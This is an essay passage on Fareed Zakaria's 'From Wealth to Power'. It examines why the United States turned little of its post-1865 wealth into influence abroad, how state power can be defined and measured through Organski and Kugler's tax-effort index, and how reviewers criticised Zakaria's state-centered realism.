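# State power and national power: why rich countries do not always expand

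## A rich country with little influence: the puzzle of the United States after 1865

Fareed Zakaria's *From Wealth to Power* (1998) examines why some countries turn their wealth into influence abroad while others, at least for a time, do not. Its main case is the United States from the end of the Civil War in 1865 to 1908, the last full year of Theodore Roosevelt's presidency. Zakaria explains the difference by distinguishing national power, which is all of a country's economic, demographic and military resources, from state power, which is the part of those resources that the central government can extract and use for its own purposes. He argues that the United States after the Civil War was a very rich country whose government commanded little of its wealth. The case troubled theorists of international politics because many of them expected wealth and influence to rise together.

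### The figures

Zakaria cites a calculation that the American economy grew by an average of 5 percent a year between 1873 and 1913, against 1.6 percent in Britain. At those rates, the American economy grew sevenfold over the forty years, while Britain's less than doubled. By 1885, he writes, the United States had overtaken Britain and held the largest share of world manufacturing output. Yet around 1890 its army ranked fourteenth in the world, behind Bulgaria's, and its navy was weaker than Italy's. Between 1865 and 1890 it acquired Alaska, the tiny Midway Islands and basing rights in Samoa, while Britain and France each took more than three million square miles of new colonies. David Gordon goes through these figures in The Mises Review's *Foreign Policy as Pseudo-Science* (1998) and writes that the facts are not in dispute, though he is hostile to Zakaria's whole method.

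These measures are not equally good evidence. The growth rate runs to 1913, which includes fifteen years after the 1898 war with Spain that gave the United States an overseas empire. The manufacturing share is better evidence of how strong the economy already was before 1898. Princeton University Press, in its summary of *From Wealth to Power* (1999), goes further and calls the United States the richest country in the world by 1885, but a populous country can lead in total output while its people are poorer on average than those of a smaller one.

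The Correlates of War, an academic dataset on states and their armed forces, provides an independent check on the military side. *From Colony to Superpower VII* (2008), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post on a history of American foreign relations, gives the dataset's averages for 1877 to 1893.

| Country | Share of population in uniform (%) | Military spending per person ($) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1.47 | 0.93 |
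| Spain | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Britain | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Italy | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Germany | 0.53 | 1.02 |
| United States | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The United States had about 50 million inhabitants at the census of 1880, so a share of 0.07 percent means some 35,000 soldiers and sailors. Italy, with about 28 million people, would have had around 200,000. The gap in spending was smaller. Multiplying spending per person by population gives roughly the same total for both countries, though the American economy was far larger. These figures are what one would expect if the American army ranked about fourteenth, but they don't prove its exact position.

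Italy seemed a full member of the European great-power system, although Paul Kennedy, in *The Position of the Powers, 1885–1914*, a chapter of *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), describes its army and navy as respectable but "not especially large". The United States did not count as one, even though the same source puts its industrial base level with Britain's.

Americans had not always been so reluctant to expand. FEE's *From Wealth to Power* (1999), a review for the Foundation for Economic Education, describes how a union of thirteen states east of the Mississippi had already pushed its way to the Pacific. Alan Ryan, a political theorist who reviewed the book in Times Higher Education's *A theory of growing concerns* (1998), notes that the country had wanted most of the Caribbean islands for a hundred years. During the Civil War, the federal government had also raised hundreds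 of thousands of troops and a first-rate navy. The country wanted to expand and had recently had the armed forces to do so, yet for about a quarter of a century its growing wealth led to very little expansion. European statesmen called this condition the "Dutch disease", after the eighteenth-century Netherlands, which was rich but did not expand to match.

### What realists claim about states

Zakaria writes as a realist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations*, realists see states as the main actors in world politics, each concerned with its own security and interests and struggling with the others for power. Their usual opponents, liberals and idealists, put more weight on cooperation. No authority stands above states to enforce their agreements, a condition realists call anarchy.

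*Is Anybody Still a Realist?* (Legro and Moravcsik 1999) reduces realism to three assumptions. States are rational and act as single units; their underlying goals are fixed and in conflict; and the distribution of material resources settles the bargaining between them, because a well-supplied state can threaten or bribe with less sacrifice. Legro and Moravcsik infer that states in a similar strategic situation will extract a similar proportion of their domestic resources. The United States appears to be an exception, since the proportion of its people in uniform was a tenth of Italy's. Either it faced a different situation, with an ocean on each side and weak neighbours, or its government could not extract what the Italian government could. Much of the argument among realists over this case is about which explanation is right.

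Classical realists, as Zakaria uses the label, hold that states expand because they can. A nation's power determines its interests, so as it grows stronger relative to others, it wants more and tries to expand. Gideon Rose's review article *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (1998) quotes the political scientist Robert Gilpin, who similarly holds that a wealthier and more powerful state will choose a larger bundle of security and welfare goals. Rose, however, denies that any single, straightforward classical realism exists. Zakaria thinks older writers were careless about whether states expand to get resources or because they already have them, and he argues that resources come first and ambition follows. The American record is hard to reconcile with this view, which implies that the United States should have been expanding briskly by the 1870s.

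Another gap concerns motive. Howl at Pluto's *From Wealth to Power reconsidered* (2011), a blog post, asks why a state that is already safe should want influence and, as far as its author recalls, finds no answer in the book. Several answers were available. John Mearsheimer argues that expansion is the surest way to be secure under anarchy. The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought it an inherited impulse with no real object. The historians of the Wisconsin School traced American expansion to the search for overseas markets, and the racial ideology of the 1890s is another possible explanation. The omission matters because, if Americans went abroad for markets or out of a belief in a civilising mission, a change in those motives might explain the timing of expansion without any change in the strength of the government.

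Defensive realists hold that states expand because they must. In their view, security is often plentiful, and a sensible government can stay at home until a powerful and aggressive rival appears, then arm itself or find allies to restore the balance. They expect states that want only security to clash mainly when military technology favours the attacker, and they attribute most other aggression to governments that misread their situation. This seems to fit the United States of the 1880s rather well, since no great power menaced it and it kept a small army. Zakaria objects that leaders can present almost any conquest as self-defence, as Stalin did when he took eastern Poland, so security is hard to test as an explanation. He also argues that the United States usually narrowed its interests when it met a real threat and became more active as it grew safer, the opposite of what the theory predicts.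 Rose adds that a country's strength affects what its leaders regard as a threat. American officials in the early Cold War worried about possible future challenges to their wider environment, which only a very strong country can do.

Reviewers disagreed about how much this argument weakens defensive realism. Lynn-Jones (1998), in *Realism and America's Rise*, was persuaded that American leaders sought a larger role when they saw their country's power increase, but found the attack on defensive realism more stimulating than convincing. The historian Robert Beisner, in *Strong State, Weaker Theory*, questions the need to choose between the two explanations. A rising state might respond both to its own government's strength and to the level of threat around it, and the American case does not obviously rule that out.

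Neoclassical realists, whom Rose named in 1998, answer that a country's power sets the broad limits of its foreign policy, and that perceptions and domestic institutions decide what happens within them. Rose was writing about an anthology and four books: Zakaria's, William Wohlforth's on the Soviet Union, Thomas Christensen's on the United States and China, and Randall Schweller's on the Second World War. All four begin with relative material power, as other realists do. Over the long run, they expect a state to seek more influence as its power rises and less as its power falls, but they expect this link to be much looser over shorter periods. In *Neoclassical realism, the state, and foreign policy*, Taliaferro, Lobell and Ripsman stress that this is a family of theories with no single agreed version, and that these theories try to explain a particular country's strategy at a particular time,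 whereas earlier structural theorists looked for recurrent patterns in the international system as a whole.

### The missing transmission belt

Rose argues that no perfect "transmission belt" links a country's material capabilities to its conduct abroad. The image comes from Aaron Friedberg's study of Britain between 1895 and 1905. Friedberg observed that most structural theorists assume officials reliably notice shifts in power and rationally adjust policy. He found that the British government did not work this smoothly. Different departments assessed different aspects of the country's decline, officials relied on simple numerical indicators because these were familiar, and the response was halting and inconsistent.

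Rose gives several reasons why a country's foreign policy may not match its material power. Leaders act on the power they think their country has, and their estimate may lag years behind the facts until a war or crisis suddenly corrects it. Even leaders who judge correctly may be unable to use the country's resources, because legislatures, local governments or taxpayers hold them. Two countries with the same gross capabilities but different institutions will then behave differently. Finally, international pressures limit a government's options but are seldom precise enough to determine which one it chooses.

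In this scheme, perceptions and institutions are intervening variables, which are factors that come between a cause and its effect and change how one produces the other. They work like a valve on a water pipe. No water flows without pressure, but at a given pressure the flow depends on how far the valve is open. Relative power is the pressure, and the strength of the government is one of the valves. A strong government in a poor country therefore cannot reach very far, and a rich country with a weak government may not reach much further.

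This arrangement separates the neoclassical realists from writers who think that foreign policy comes directly from domestic politics, for instance from ideology or party competition. Those writers have trouble explaining why countries with similar institutions so often act differently abroad. Legro and Moravcsik nevertheless think the scheme abandons realism. Once institutions and beliefs decide how much a government extracts, they argue, the explanation rests on causes that liberals and students of ideas had always proposed, and the word "realist" misleads readers about what the evidence supports. They say the dispute is about more than labels, and they have a point, because an author who can appeal to power, perception or institutions as needed can explain nearly any outcome. Zakaria is less open to this criticism than some, because he relies mainly on one domestic factor, state power,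 and his argument therefore requires a weak state in the quiet years and a stronger one in the 1890s.

### What counts as expansion

In this debate, expansion means an increase in a state's territory, bases, protectorates or political influence abroad. Influence is the hardest of these to observe, and for the late nineteenth century Zakaria treats territory as the "ultimate measure" of influence. Territory is a practical measure because an annexation has a date, a treaty and an area, and because European governments of the time competed for colonies.

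Beisner objects that states have found many other ways to gain influence, and that counting territory prejudges the old question of whether the United States became a power only in 1898. The objection is fair, because a government that shuts a rival out of a neighbouring country, or wins trading privileges there, gains influence without gaining territory. Area is also a crude unit. Alaska covers nearly 600,000 square miles, roughly a fifth of what Zakaria credits to Britain or to France, so by area the American performance looks less feeble than a list of three acquisitions suggests. Counting territory also leaves out the wars in which the United States subdued Native American peoples on land it already claimed, in the same decades when it appeared so passive abroad.

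Even so, the small army and low spending remain puzzling whatever one concludes about territory. The puzzle depends more on the comparison with Europe. Gordon argues in The Mises Review that a habit of European states in one period is not a law of human conduct, and that without such a law American restraint needs no special explanation. Gordon adds that the framers of the Constitution meant to make war and conquest difficult, and for a time they succeeded. But this last point concedes more to Zakaria than Gordon seems to notice, because institutions that restrain an ambitious president are the kind of cause Zakaria has in mind.

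Historians of the period have mostly asked why the United States turned to expansion in the years before the First World War. Zakaria compared the country's wealth with its conduct, and both with Europe's, and found it more puzzling "why America did not expand more and sooner".

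## What state power is and how it can be measured

### The definition and its two parts

Near the start of his book, Zakaria defines state power as "that portion of national power the government can extract for its purposes", and he adds that it reflects "the ease with which central decisionmakers can achieve their ends". His account of American restraint depends on this definition. He uses the term because governments, rather than nations as a whole, make foreign policy. Rose quotes both the term and this reason for it.

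The definition covers extraction and decision authority. Extraction means that a government takes money, labour and goods from society through taxes, borrowing, conscription or requisition. Decision authority is the ability of central leaders (in the United States, the president) to commit the country even when legislatures, local governments or interest groups want to stop them.

Zakaria's verb, "reflects", leaves it unclear whether the ease of acting is part of state power or only a sign of it. But Beisner quotes another sentence from the book, in which Zakaria says no state is strong without both centralised decision-making and access to material resources. So it seems fair to treat these as two parts of state power, and a government can have one without the other. An absolute monarch may be free to declare war but have no money to pay an army, while a prime minister with a full treasury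 may lose every vote on sending troops abroad.

Extraction and decision authority overlap where a legislature controls taxation, because refusing to vote money limits both what the government has and what it can do. A workable rule is to count votes on taxes, loans and the size of the army under extraction, and votes on treaties, annexations and wars under decision authority. Buying territory from another country still requires both extraction and decision authority.

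Zakaria's own scheme is more detailed. According to Amr Sabet's review of the book in the *American Journal of Islamic Social Sciences*, it has four dimensions of the state: scope, autonomy, coherence and capacity. States range from cohesive, autonomous, wealthy and "maximal" to divided, poor, minimal and penetrated by groups in society. Capacity, in the sense of wealth, belongs with extraction. Autonomy from society and coherence within the government both bear on decision authority. Scope, the range of tasks a government takes on, fits neither part well, since a government may run schools and railways but have no resources left for a navy.

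There is some evidence that the components of state power do not always occur together. Kocher (2010), in *State Capacity as a Conceptual Variable*, distinguishes five things that scholars of civil war have called state strength, among them fiscal capacity and a lack of institutional constraint on rulers, and sees no reason to expect them to coincide. Rich industrial countries have mostly had heavily constrained executives, while the socialist states of the twentieth century generally had lower incomes and much freer executives. How these two groups ranked on any single score for "state strength" would depend on the weight its designer gave each component.

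### Neighbouring definitions

Other neoclassical realists use terms close to Zakaria's. Christensen's "national political power" is the ability of leaders to mobilise a nation's people and materials behind their security policies. Power in this sense varies by policy, because leaders may easily raise money for one conflict but be unable to raise it for another. Christensen's argument about the early Cold War depends on that difference.

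Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, defines state power as the relative ability of a state to extract and mobilise resources from domestic society, and says it depends on nationalism and ideology as well as institutions. This definition leaves out contests over how to use the resources. Götz, a scholar of Russian policy in the Baltic, includes them in a definition that combines extraction with autonomy, meaning a government's ability to make and carry out decisions against the wishes of powerful interest groups. Borges, Smith and Eslami (2025) report and adopt Götz's definition in *State capacity, military modernisation, and balancing*.

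The choice of definition hardly matters for most countries, because a government that taxes well and decides freely is strong by any of these definitions. The definitions disagree about governments that do only one of these things. The three countries in the table are invented.

| Invented country | Zakaria | Christensen | Taliaferro | Götz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes heavily, but its legislature rejects most foreign commitments | Large resources, little decision authority | Weak for each policy the legislature rejects | Strong | Strong extraction, autonomy uncertain |
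| Collects little tax, but citizens lend and enlist freely for a popular war | Strong while the enthusiasm lasts | Strong for that war, perhaps for nothing else | Strong, since nationalism counts | Mobilises well, taxes badly, autonomy untested |
| Nobody can overrule the ruler, but the treasury is empty | Few resources, full decision authority | Weak | Weak | Weak extraction, strong autonomy |

The country with the obstructive legislature matters most for the American case. Under Taliaferro's definition its government is strong, so something other than state weakness would have to explain its restraint abroad. Under Zakaria's definition the government is weak, and the legislature explains the restraint. Götz's definition falls somewhere between, because a legislature is not an interest group but may well act for one. A finding about "strong states" in one author's work therefore needs some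 checking before it can support another's.

### An illustration with two countries

Suppose Country A produces 100 units a year and its government can use 5 percent of them, or 5 units. Country B produces only 40, but its government can use 20 percent, or 8 units. A has two and a half times B's national power, but B has more state power. If their leaders have equal decision authority, a classical realist would expect A to be more ambitious abroad, while Zakaria would expect B to be.

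Suppose A's usable resources rise from 5 units to 10 while B does not change. A can do this by doubling either its output or its rate of extraction and keeping the other constant. Classical realism predicts expansion when national power grows. State-centered realism, Zakaria's name for his own theory, predicts it when leaders see state power growing. In the table, leaders are assumed to judge state power correctly, and an additional case shows A's economy growing faster than its government.

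| Change in country A | Output | Rate | Usable units | Classical realism predicts | State-centered realism predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output doubles | 200 | 5% | 10 | Expansion | Expansion |
| Rate doubles | 100 | 10% | 10 | No change | Expansion |
| Output doubles, rate halves | 200 | 2.5% | 5 | Expansion | No change |

Of the two ways to reach 10 units, only doubling the rate helps distinguish between the theories. When output doubles at a constant rate, national and state power grow together, so a historian who finds that A then expanded cannot tell which was responsible. The case of the outgrown government also distinguishes between the theories, and it is closer to how Zakaria sees the United States after the Civil War.

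In practice, the rate tends to rise with wealth. Sabet objects that, by Zakaria's own account, the growth of the American economy created the need for a professional bureaucracy, so national power ends up explaining state power. The objection is good where output and the rate rise together, because a classical realist can then attribute the whole effect to wealth acting through the government. It is weaker where a long delay separates the two, as in the delay Zakaria set out to explain.

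### Low taxes: unable or unwilling

The illustration assumes that we know what share of output a government can use, but historical records give only the share it did use. A government that takes 5 percent may be unable to take more, or it may see no reason to. Observed extraction is therefore a lower limit on possible extraction, and the gap between them could be zero or very large.

Writers on taxation distinguish a state's need for money from its ability to collect it. *The Great Revenue Divergence*, a study of why some states came to raise much more revenue than others, calls these fiscal demand and fiscal supply. Demand often comes from foreign wars, while supply depends on officials who know enough about the population to assess what each person owes. The study finds that neither demand theories nor supply theories alone can account for the divergence. In these terms, a defensive realist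 would attribute low American taxes to a lack of demand.

Whether a state is unable or unwilling to raise money also depends on whose wishes count as the state's. If a president asks for money and Congress refuses, Zakaria has to call this inability, because his central decisionmakers wanted the money and could not get it. Anyone who regards Congress as part of the government would call it unwillingness. Revenue figures cannot settle this disagreement. Zakaria's choice is reasonable for his purpose, because the presidents and secretaries of state in his story had plans for expansion and could not carry them out. But it has the odd consequence that a Congress that faithfully represents voters who dislike taxes counts as a weakness of the state.

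Sometimes the leaders themselves are unwilling. Beisner gives the example of Herbert Hoover, president from 1929 to 1933, whose policy came more from an ideological suspicion of centralised government than from doubt about what the government could do.

Other evidence can narrow the range. A tax that a government enacted but failed to collect suggests that it was unable to raise the money, while a tax that no official ever proposed suggests that it did not want to. Emergencies also help, because the government clearly wants the money then. Sabet argues that the Civil War proved that Washington could extract resources if and when it needed them, which suggests that low peacetime taxes were partly a choice. Still, a government that could tax people to save the Union may not have been able to tax them for a naval base in the Caribbean, and Zakaria needs to know whether it could do the latter.

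### Relative political capacity

Two political scientists, A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler, tried to put a number on the gap. Organski and Kugler (1977), in *Estimating Outcomes and Consequences of Interstate Wars*, a report to the Pentagon's research agency, compared the revenue a government collected with the revenue one would expect from an economy like its own. They called the ratio "tax effort", and later work calls it relative political capacity:

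relative political capacity = actual tax share of output ÷ tax share predicted from the country's economy

A value of 1 means the government collects as much as governments with similar economies usually do. Values above 1 mean it collects more, and values below 1 mean it collects less.

The prediction is necessary because some economies are much easier to tax than others. Exports pass through a few ports and have a known price. Mines belong to a few large firms. Subsistence farmers eat most of what they grow, which is hard to value. Kuwait or Saudi Arabia would therefore score high on a simple ratio of taxes to output, even though their money came from oil royalties and not from taxing the population. The same problem affects a figure that Borges and colleagues take from Götz, the rise in Russian tax revenue from 9.2 percent of GDP in 1998 to 24.5 percent in 2006. Götz reads the rise as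 growing state capacity. Tax reform certainly contributed, but oil prices also rose several-fold in those years.

Organski and Kugler borrowed their method from fiscal economists, chiefly Raja Chelliah and Roy Bahl. They took 909 yearly observations of countries between 1950 and 1975 and fitted an equation by multiple regression, which finds the weights that best predict the tax share from the other figures. With all shares in percent, it reads:

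predicted tax share = 11.655 + 0.230 × (year number, with 1950 as 1) + 0.128 × (exports) − 0.143 × (agriculture) + 0.119 × (mining) + 23.869 if the economy is centrally planned

An invented market economy in 1970, which is year 21, has exports at 20 percent of output, agriculture at 30 and mining at 5. The constant and the year together give about 16.5. Exports add 2.6, agriculture subtracts 4.3 and mining adds 0.6, so the model predicts that the government will collect about 15.4 percent of output. If it collects 10 percent, its relative political capacity is 10 ÷ 15.4, or 0.65. If it collects 20 percent, its capacity is 1.30. An oil state with exports at 50 percent, agriculture at 5 and mining at 40 has a predicted share of about 27 percent, so collecting 20 percent gives it a capacity of only 0.74.

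In 1970, Israel and North Vietnam were well above the prediction, and Mexico and Bolivia were well below it. Syria stayed close to it for most of the period.

Organski and Kugler estimated a country's power by multiplying its gross national product by this ratio raised to the power 1.75, then adding foreign aid, also weighted by the ratio. Of two countries with equal output, one with twice the ratio therefore counts as about 3.4 times as powerful. Organski and Kugler chose the exponent by judgement, giving the ratio extra weight because they had no measure of how well governments spend money.

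Organski and Kugler tested their new measure on wars. Before the 1967 war, output alone gave Egypt 61 percent of its combined power with Israel, and an index of military, industrial and population figures was further off, at 73 percent. The new measure put Israel ahead. It also reversed the estimate for Vietnam and made the two sides in Korea roughly equal. These results are suggestive, but Organski and Kugler deliberately picked wars that the older measures got wrong, and they knew the outcomes when they chose their weights.

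The measure has several limits, some of which matter for the American case. The equation accounts for 58 percent of the variation in tax shares, and Organski and Kugler attribute nearly all the rest to politics, though some of it must come from bad data and missing economic factors. The equation's typical error is about five percentage points, enough to move the invented market economy's score to 0.67 or 1.33 without any political cause. Central planning raises the expected share by almost 24 points, an estimate based on three communist countries. A communist government's score therefore reflects little of the control over its economy that made such revenue possible. The ratio covers only taxes, so it leaves out conscription and borrowing, and it does not measure decision authority. Organski and Kugler also hoped to measure how far governments reached into their subjects' lives, but gave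 up because they lacked reliable data.

They assume that a low score in a poor country means its leaders are unable, rather than unwilling, to tax more, because needs there are so great that leaders will tax up to the political limit. This may be too generous to rulers whose supporters own the land that most needs taxing. They do not apply the index to developed countries, where some governments feel less need for revenue or face voters who object to taxes on principle, except for Israel, which had been preparing for war since its foundation. The United States of the 1880s, an industrial giant without a serious foreign enemy, looks much like the countries they exclude, so even an accurate score well below 1 would not show that the federal government was weak.

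Kugler later joined Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues in criticizing the index. Their *Assessing the Power of Nations* (2021) points out that the index's scores are comparable only between countries with similar incomes and economic structures. It works for comparing Britain with Germany but much less well for comparing the United States with China. Taxes also get harder to raise as they increase, so Guatemala could raise its taxes from 10 to 15 percent of output more easily than Belgium could from 45 to 50.

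Their replacement, absolute political extraction, measures how close a government comes to the highest tax share it could feasibly collect, given the country's economy, education and working population. They multiply the result by a score based on life expectancy to get a figure between 0 and 1. The highest feasible share is a better standard than an average for judging how much a government could extract. But a government may choose to tax less than it could, and a long-lived population is not obviously easier to tax.

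### Keeping foreign policy out of the measure

A government's strength should be measured separately from what it achieves abroad. If a strong state just means one that expands, then "strong states expand" is true by definition and no historical evidence could count against it. Wohlforth, whom Rose quotes, similarly calls it "a dubious analytical exercise" to infer the balance of power from outcomes and then use that balance to explain them.

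Kocher tests for circular explanations by asking whether the opposite claim makes sense. One example is the claim that an insurgency broke out in Afghanistan in 2006 because the state had a low capacity to prevent one. The opposite claim, that it broke out in spite of the state's capacity to prevent it, makes no sense, so the original claim explains nothing. Kocher compares the original claim to a joke in Molière, where a medical student explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue. "Washington did not annex the island because the state was too weak to annex it" fails in the same way. "Washington did not annex the island because it had too few officials to govern it" may be false, but it is a real explanation, since one can count the officials without knowing what happened to the island.

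Military spending is a poor measure of state capacity. Borges and colleagues criticise scholars who use it this way because it treats a state's capacity and its armed forces as the same thing. Military spending also reflects what a state chooses to do, not only what it is able to do. Fisunoglu and colleagues say that a widely used index of national capability exaggerated Soviet strength before 1990 because the Soviet Union's military budget was huge.

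The danger of circular reasoning is greater with decision authority, which has no unit like the dollar. One could easily infer a president's authority from the annexations that went through. It is safer to use evidence from domestic affairs, such as who appoints and dismisses officials, who draws up the budget, or whether a president's vetoes hold. But Kocher insists that a capacity is always a capacity for something in particular, and a president who gets his way over customs officers may still lose a treaty in the Senate. The best evidence probably lies in between, in matters like control of the diplomatic service, which bear on foreign policy but are not the decisions the theory has to explain.

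The timing of the measurements also matters, because wars raise taxes. Israel's high score is partly a result of its long readiness for war, and a country that expands by fighting will usually see its revenue and executive authority rise, whatever caused the expansion. Zakaria claims that the modern American state emerged in the 1880s and 1890s mainly to cope with the domestic pressures of industrialisation. If he is right, revenue, staffing and presidential control should have grown before the war with Spain in 1898. Figures from later years may only reflect the war.

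## The argument from state power to expansion, premise by premise

Zakaria's explanation of the American case rests on a general claim about states, which one can write out as four premises and a conclusion.

1. States seek influence over their surroundings, and they want more of it as their means grow.
2. Leaders, not nations as a whole, make foreign policy.
3. Leaders can use only what their government can extract from society, and only as far as legislatures, local governments and interest groups let them.
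4. Leaders act on the power they think they have, and their estimate tends to shift suddenly, after a war or a crisis.
5. So leaders expand their country's influence abroad when they perceive an increase in state power.

The conclusion is close to Zakaria's own wording, quoted by Beisner, that statesmen expand "when they perceive a relative increase in state power, not national power". The claim concerns changes in state power and doesn't specify how much expansion a given increase should produce. The American case can therefore count in the theory's favour even though, as Ryan notes, Zakaria admits that the American government lagged far behind the European ones around 1900.

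The premise about influence is ambiguous because a state's means could be either the nation's or the government's. According to a passage that Rose quotes, presidents and secretaries of state after the Civil War "tried repeatedly" to turn the nation's rising power into influence abroad, and failed. Their ambitions had evidently grown with the country's wealth while the state stayed weak. Princeton University Press similarly writes in its summary of the book that administrations wanted more influence when they saw the economy's relative growth, and then had to cut back their plans.

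On this reading, a weak state stops leaders from carrying out their plans to expand. On the reading in the conclusion, leaders who see that their state is weak should not be trying very hard in the first place. The archives should contain many proposals that Congress rejected or the government could not pay for if the first reading is right, and few proposals at all if the second is. Zakaria's account of the 1860s is one of rejected proposals, so his theory seems to explain which plans succeed better than it explains which plans leaders make.

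### What the theory predicts and what would refute it

Defensive realism, as Zakaria states it, predicts that nations exert themselves "in times of insecurity, against powerful nations with aggressive intentions". The two theories make the same prediction in only some situations.

| State power as leaders see it | Threat from abroad | State-centered realism predicts | Defensive realism predicts |
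|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | High | Expansion | Expansion, arming or alliances |
| Rising | Low | Expansion | No expansion |
| Not rising | High | No expansion | Expansion, arming or alliances |
| Not rising | Low | No expansion | No expansion |

The most useful test case is a government that is growing stronger and faces no serious threat. A threatened government whose power is not rising is less informative, because it may arm or find an ally instead of expanding, and either response is consistent with defensive realism. Zakaria thinks the American record supports his argument in both situations. To show this, he sorts fifty-four opportunities to expand between 1865 and 1908.

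It would count against his theory if leaders passed up good opportunities to expand even though they knew that their state had grown stronger, or if they expanded on a large scale while believing that it was as weak as ever. It would also count against the theory if expansion closely followed the growth of wealth and the tax offices and ministries came only afterwards, because classical realism would then explain as much without the concept of state power.

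American leaders seem to have let opportunities to expand pass in the 1930s. The federal government grew quickly under Franklin Roosevelt, yet for most of the decade the United States kept out of the crises in Europe and Asia. Ryan reports that Zakaria mentions only in passing that state-centered realism does not help to explain American policy in those years, and Ryan takes this as a sign that Zakaria hardly regards it as a theory. That is a little harsh, since Zakaria offers his theories as "first-cut" explanations and concedes that none can cover every case. But the decade still does not fit his theory, which rules out a strengthening state with a withdrawn foreign policy.

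Reviewers disagreed about whether Zakaria was more successful in criticizing defensive realism or in defending his own theory. Ryan thought the criticism was more successful. Lynn-Jones, a co-editor of *International Security* whose own work Rose lists among defensive realist writings, thought the defense was.

Defensive realists have a partial reply, because they do not claim that states never expand without a threat. Jack Snyder, whose work gave the school its name, traces "overexpansion" to narrow groups that profit from empire while the wider public pays for it. As Legro and Moravcsik describe his theory, these groups get their way by trading support with one another and spreading ideology. Stephen Van Evera, another defensive realist, blames mistaken fear. In a passage that Rose quotes, he writes that states "are seldom as insecure as they think they are". A defensive realist could therefore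 accept that the United States expanded in a safe decade and attribute it to lobbying or mistaken fear.

Zakaria replies that such writers end up "using domestic politics to do all the work in their theories". He also complains, fairly in Ryan's opinion, that they waver between claiming that states expand only when threatened and claiming that they should expand only then. The American case is a further difficulty for Snyder's theory, because he defines overexpansion as expanding until other powers combine against the expanding state, and no such coalition formed against the United States after 1898.

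Beisner questions the other half of Zakaria's evidence, the claim that the United States usually drew back when it met a real threat. Zakaria counts both Secretary of State Seward's slow handling of the French occupation of Mexico and the Venezuelan crisis of 1895–96 as retreats. Beisner considers the delay over Mexico deft, since the French did leave, and doubts that Washington backed down over Venezuela. If he is right, the United States seems to have met both threats firmly, as defensive realists would expect.

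### Whether growing means produce growing ambitions

The argument depends most on the premise about influence, which has the least support. Zakaria calls states "influence-maximizers" rather than seekers of resources or merely of security. Near the end of the book, in a passage that Howl at Pluto quotes, he concludes that "the more powerful they become, the more influence they seek".

Rose supports the argument with a historical comparison. In 1821, John Quincy Adams warned Americans against going abroad in search of "monsters to destroy". In 1917, Woodrow Wilson took the country to war to make the world "safe for democracy". Rose argues that Americans in both periods generally wanted their institutions to spread but differed over whether to set an example or to intervene. He thinks the search for the cause of this shift should begin with the enormous growth in American power over that period.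 That is a sensible place to start, but much besides power changed in those ninety-six years. For example, German submarines were sinking American ships by 1917, and a defensive realist would take that threat into account.

Beisner objects that capacity makes a policy possible but doesn't supply a motive for it. He compares Zakaria's account of McKinley, the president who took the Philippines, to a claim that Kennedy and Johnson went into Vietnam once they had enough troops and aircraft to do so. The troops and aircraft made the war possible, but they don't explain why an American president wanted to fight in Vietnam rather than somewhere else, or at all. Beisner also doubts that state power can explain the change in foreign policy between Carter and Reagan, who governed through much the same institutions.

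Zakaria's best reply is that he only has to explain timing. If leaders always want more influence, a change in their means can explain why they got it in 1898 and not in 1870, just as a rise in income can explain when a family buys a house it has wanted for years. The reply fails if the desire comes and goes, and there is some reason to think it does. Randall Schweller, a fellow neoclassical realist, finds the assumption of a single fixed desire for influence too limiting. Among the great powers around the Second World War, he distinguishes strongly dissatisfied ones such as Germany, which he calls "wolves", from indifferent ones such as the United States, which he calls "ostriches". Zakaria's premise rules out a state that is rich and growing stronger but indifferent to gaining influence.

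A theorist who allows states' desires to vary has to explain why some states are wolves, preferably in a way that identifies them before they attack. Rose complains that Schweller neglects this question. Rose suggests that a state may become dissatisfied just because its power has outgrown its share of territory and prestige. That would preserve the link between power and ambition, but it would not explain why the United States was an ostrich.

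The Foundation for Economic Education's review accepts that a government must be able to raise resources before it can expand, but argues that the ruling ideology decides whether it does. It adds that classical liberals have always treated limited government, peace and free trade as a package. If this is right, the same beliefs could keep a government small and stop it from expanding, and a change in those beliefs could make it both grow and expand abroad. State power and expansion would then rise together without either causing the other. To rule this out, a historian would need to find a government that became stronger while its leaders' beliefs about empire stayed the same, or one whose leaders' beliefs changed while its strength did not.

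### Leaders or the nation

The premise that leaders make foreign policy excludes the idea that the public or organised interests push reluctant leaders abroad. The Foundation's reviewer remarks that classical liberals have known for generations that leaders make foreign policy, but popular histories have often described a sensational press and an inflamed public driving a weak McKinley into war in 1898. Beisner, who is glad to see that stereotype challenged, describes a president in control of the result. McKinley had already decided to take the Philippines, and he put two opponents of empire on the peace delegation to appear hesitant, knowing that the others could outvote them.

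That is good evidence about the peace terms but weaker evidence about why the United States went to war, and McKinley's wish to appear hesitant suggests that he thought public opinion mattered. *On Systemic Paradigms and Domestic Politics* (Narizny 2017) describes the general disagreement as one about the direction of explanation. Liberal theories work from the bottom up, giving priority to what groups in society want, while neoclassical realism works from the top down, starting with the country's position among other states.

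The two directions often lead to the same prediction, as when voters oppose an annexation and Congress rejects it. Their predictions differ when a president gains freedom from Congress but public opinion does not change. Zakaria then expects expansion, while a bottom-up theorist expects little. Finding such a case requires evidence of public opinion from outside Congress, which is scarce for the nineteenth century.

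### The charge of near-tautology

Ryan reduces the theory to the statement that resources support expansion only as far as the state can use them for that purpose, and calls this a near-tautology, meaning that it is almost true by definition. A government that fails to turn its wealth into influence is either unable to do so or unwilling to try, and if both count as weakness, no case could contradict the theory. Sabet similarly objects that Zakaria comes close to tautology by attributing three decades of restraint to the need for consolidation at home.

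Historians can answer most of this charge if they measure the government's strength by its revenue, staff and control over appointments, rather than by its conduct abroad. They might then find well-staffed ministries and full treasuries but no expansion, which would contradict the theory.

The reply does not help the weaker claim that a government cannot use what it cannot obtain. That claim is close to a truism however one measures state power, and its few exceptions are cases where someone other than the government paid. The British East India Company conquered much of India with its own army and covered much of the cost from the revenue of the provinces it took, so Britain acquired an empire that its own taxpayers had mostly not funded. Because private people can start a conquest and its revenue can pay for the next one, a state with modest powers of extraction at home may still expand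 a good deal.

Once an independent measure has removed the circularity, the substantive claim left to test is that a government able to expand generally will. That claim depends on the premise about influence. Ryan seems to have noticed this too, since he calls the realist view "excessively coy" about the motives of politicians. A better measure of tax revenue would not explain those motives.

### Sudden changes of perception

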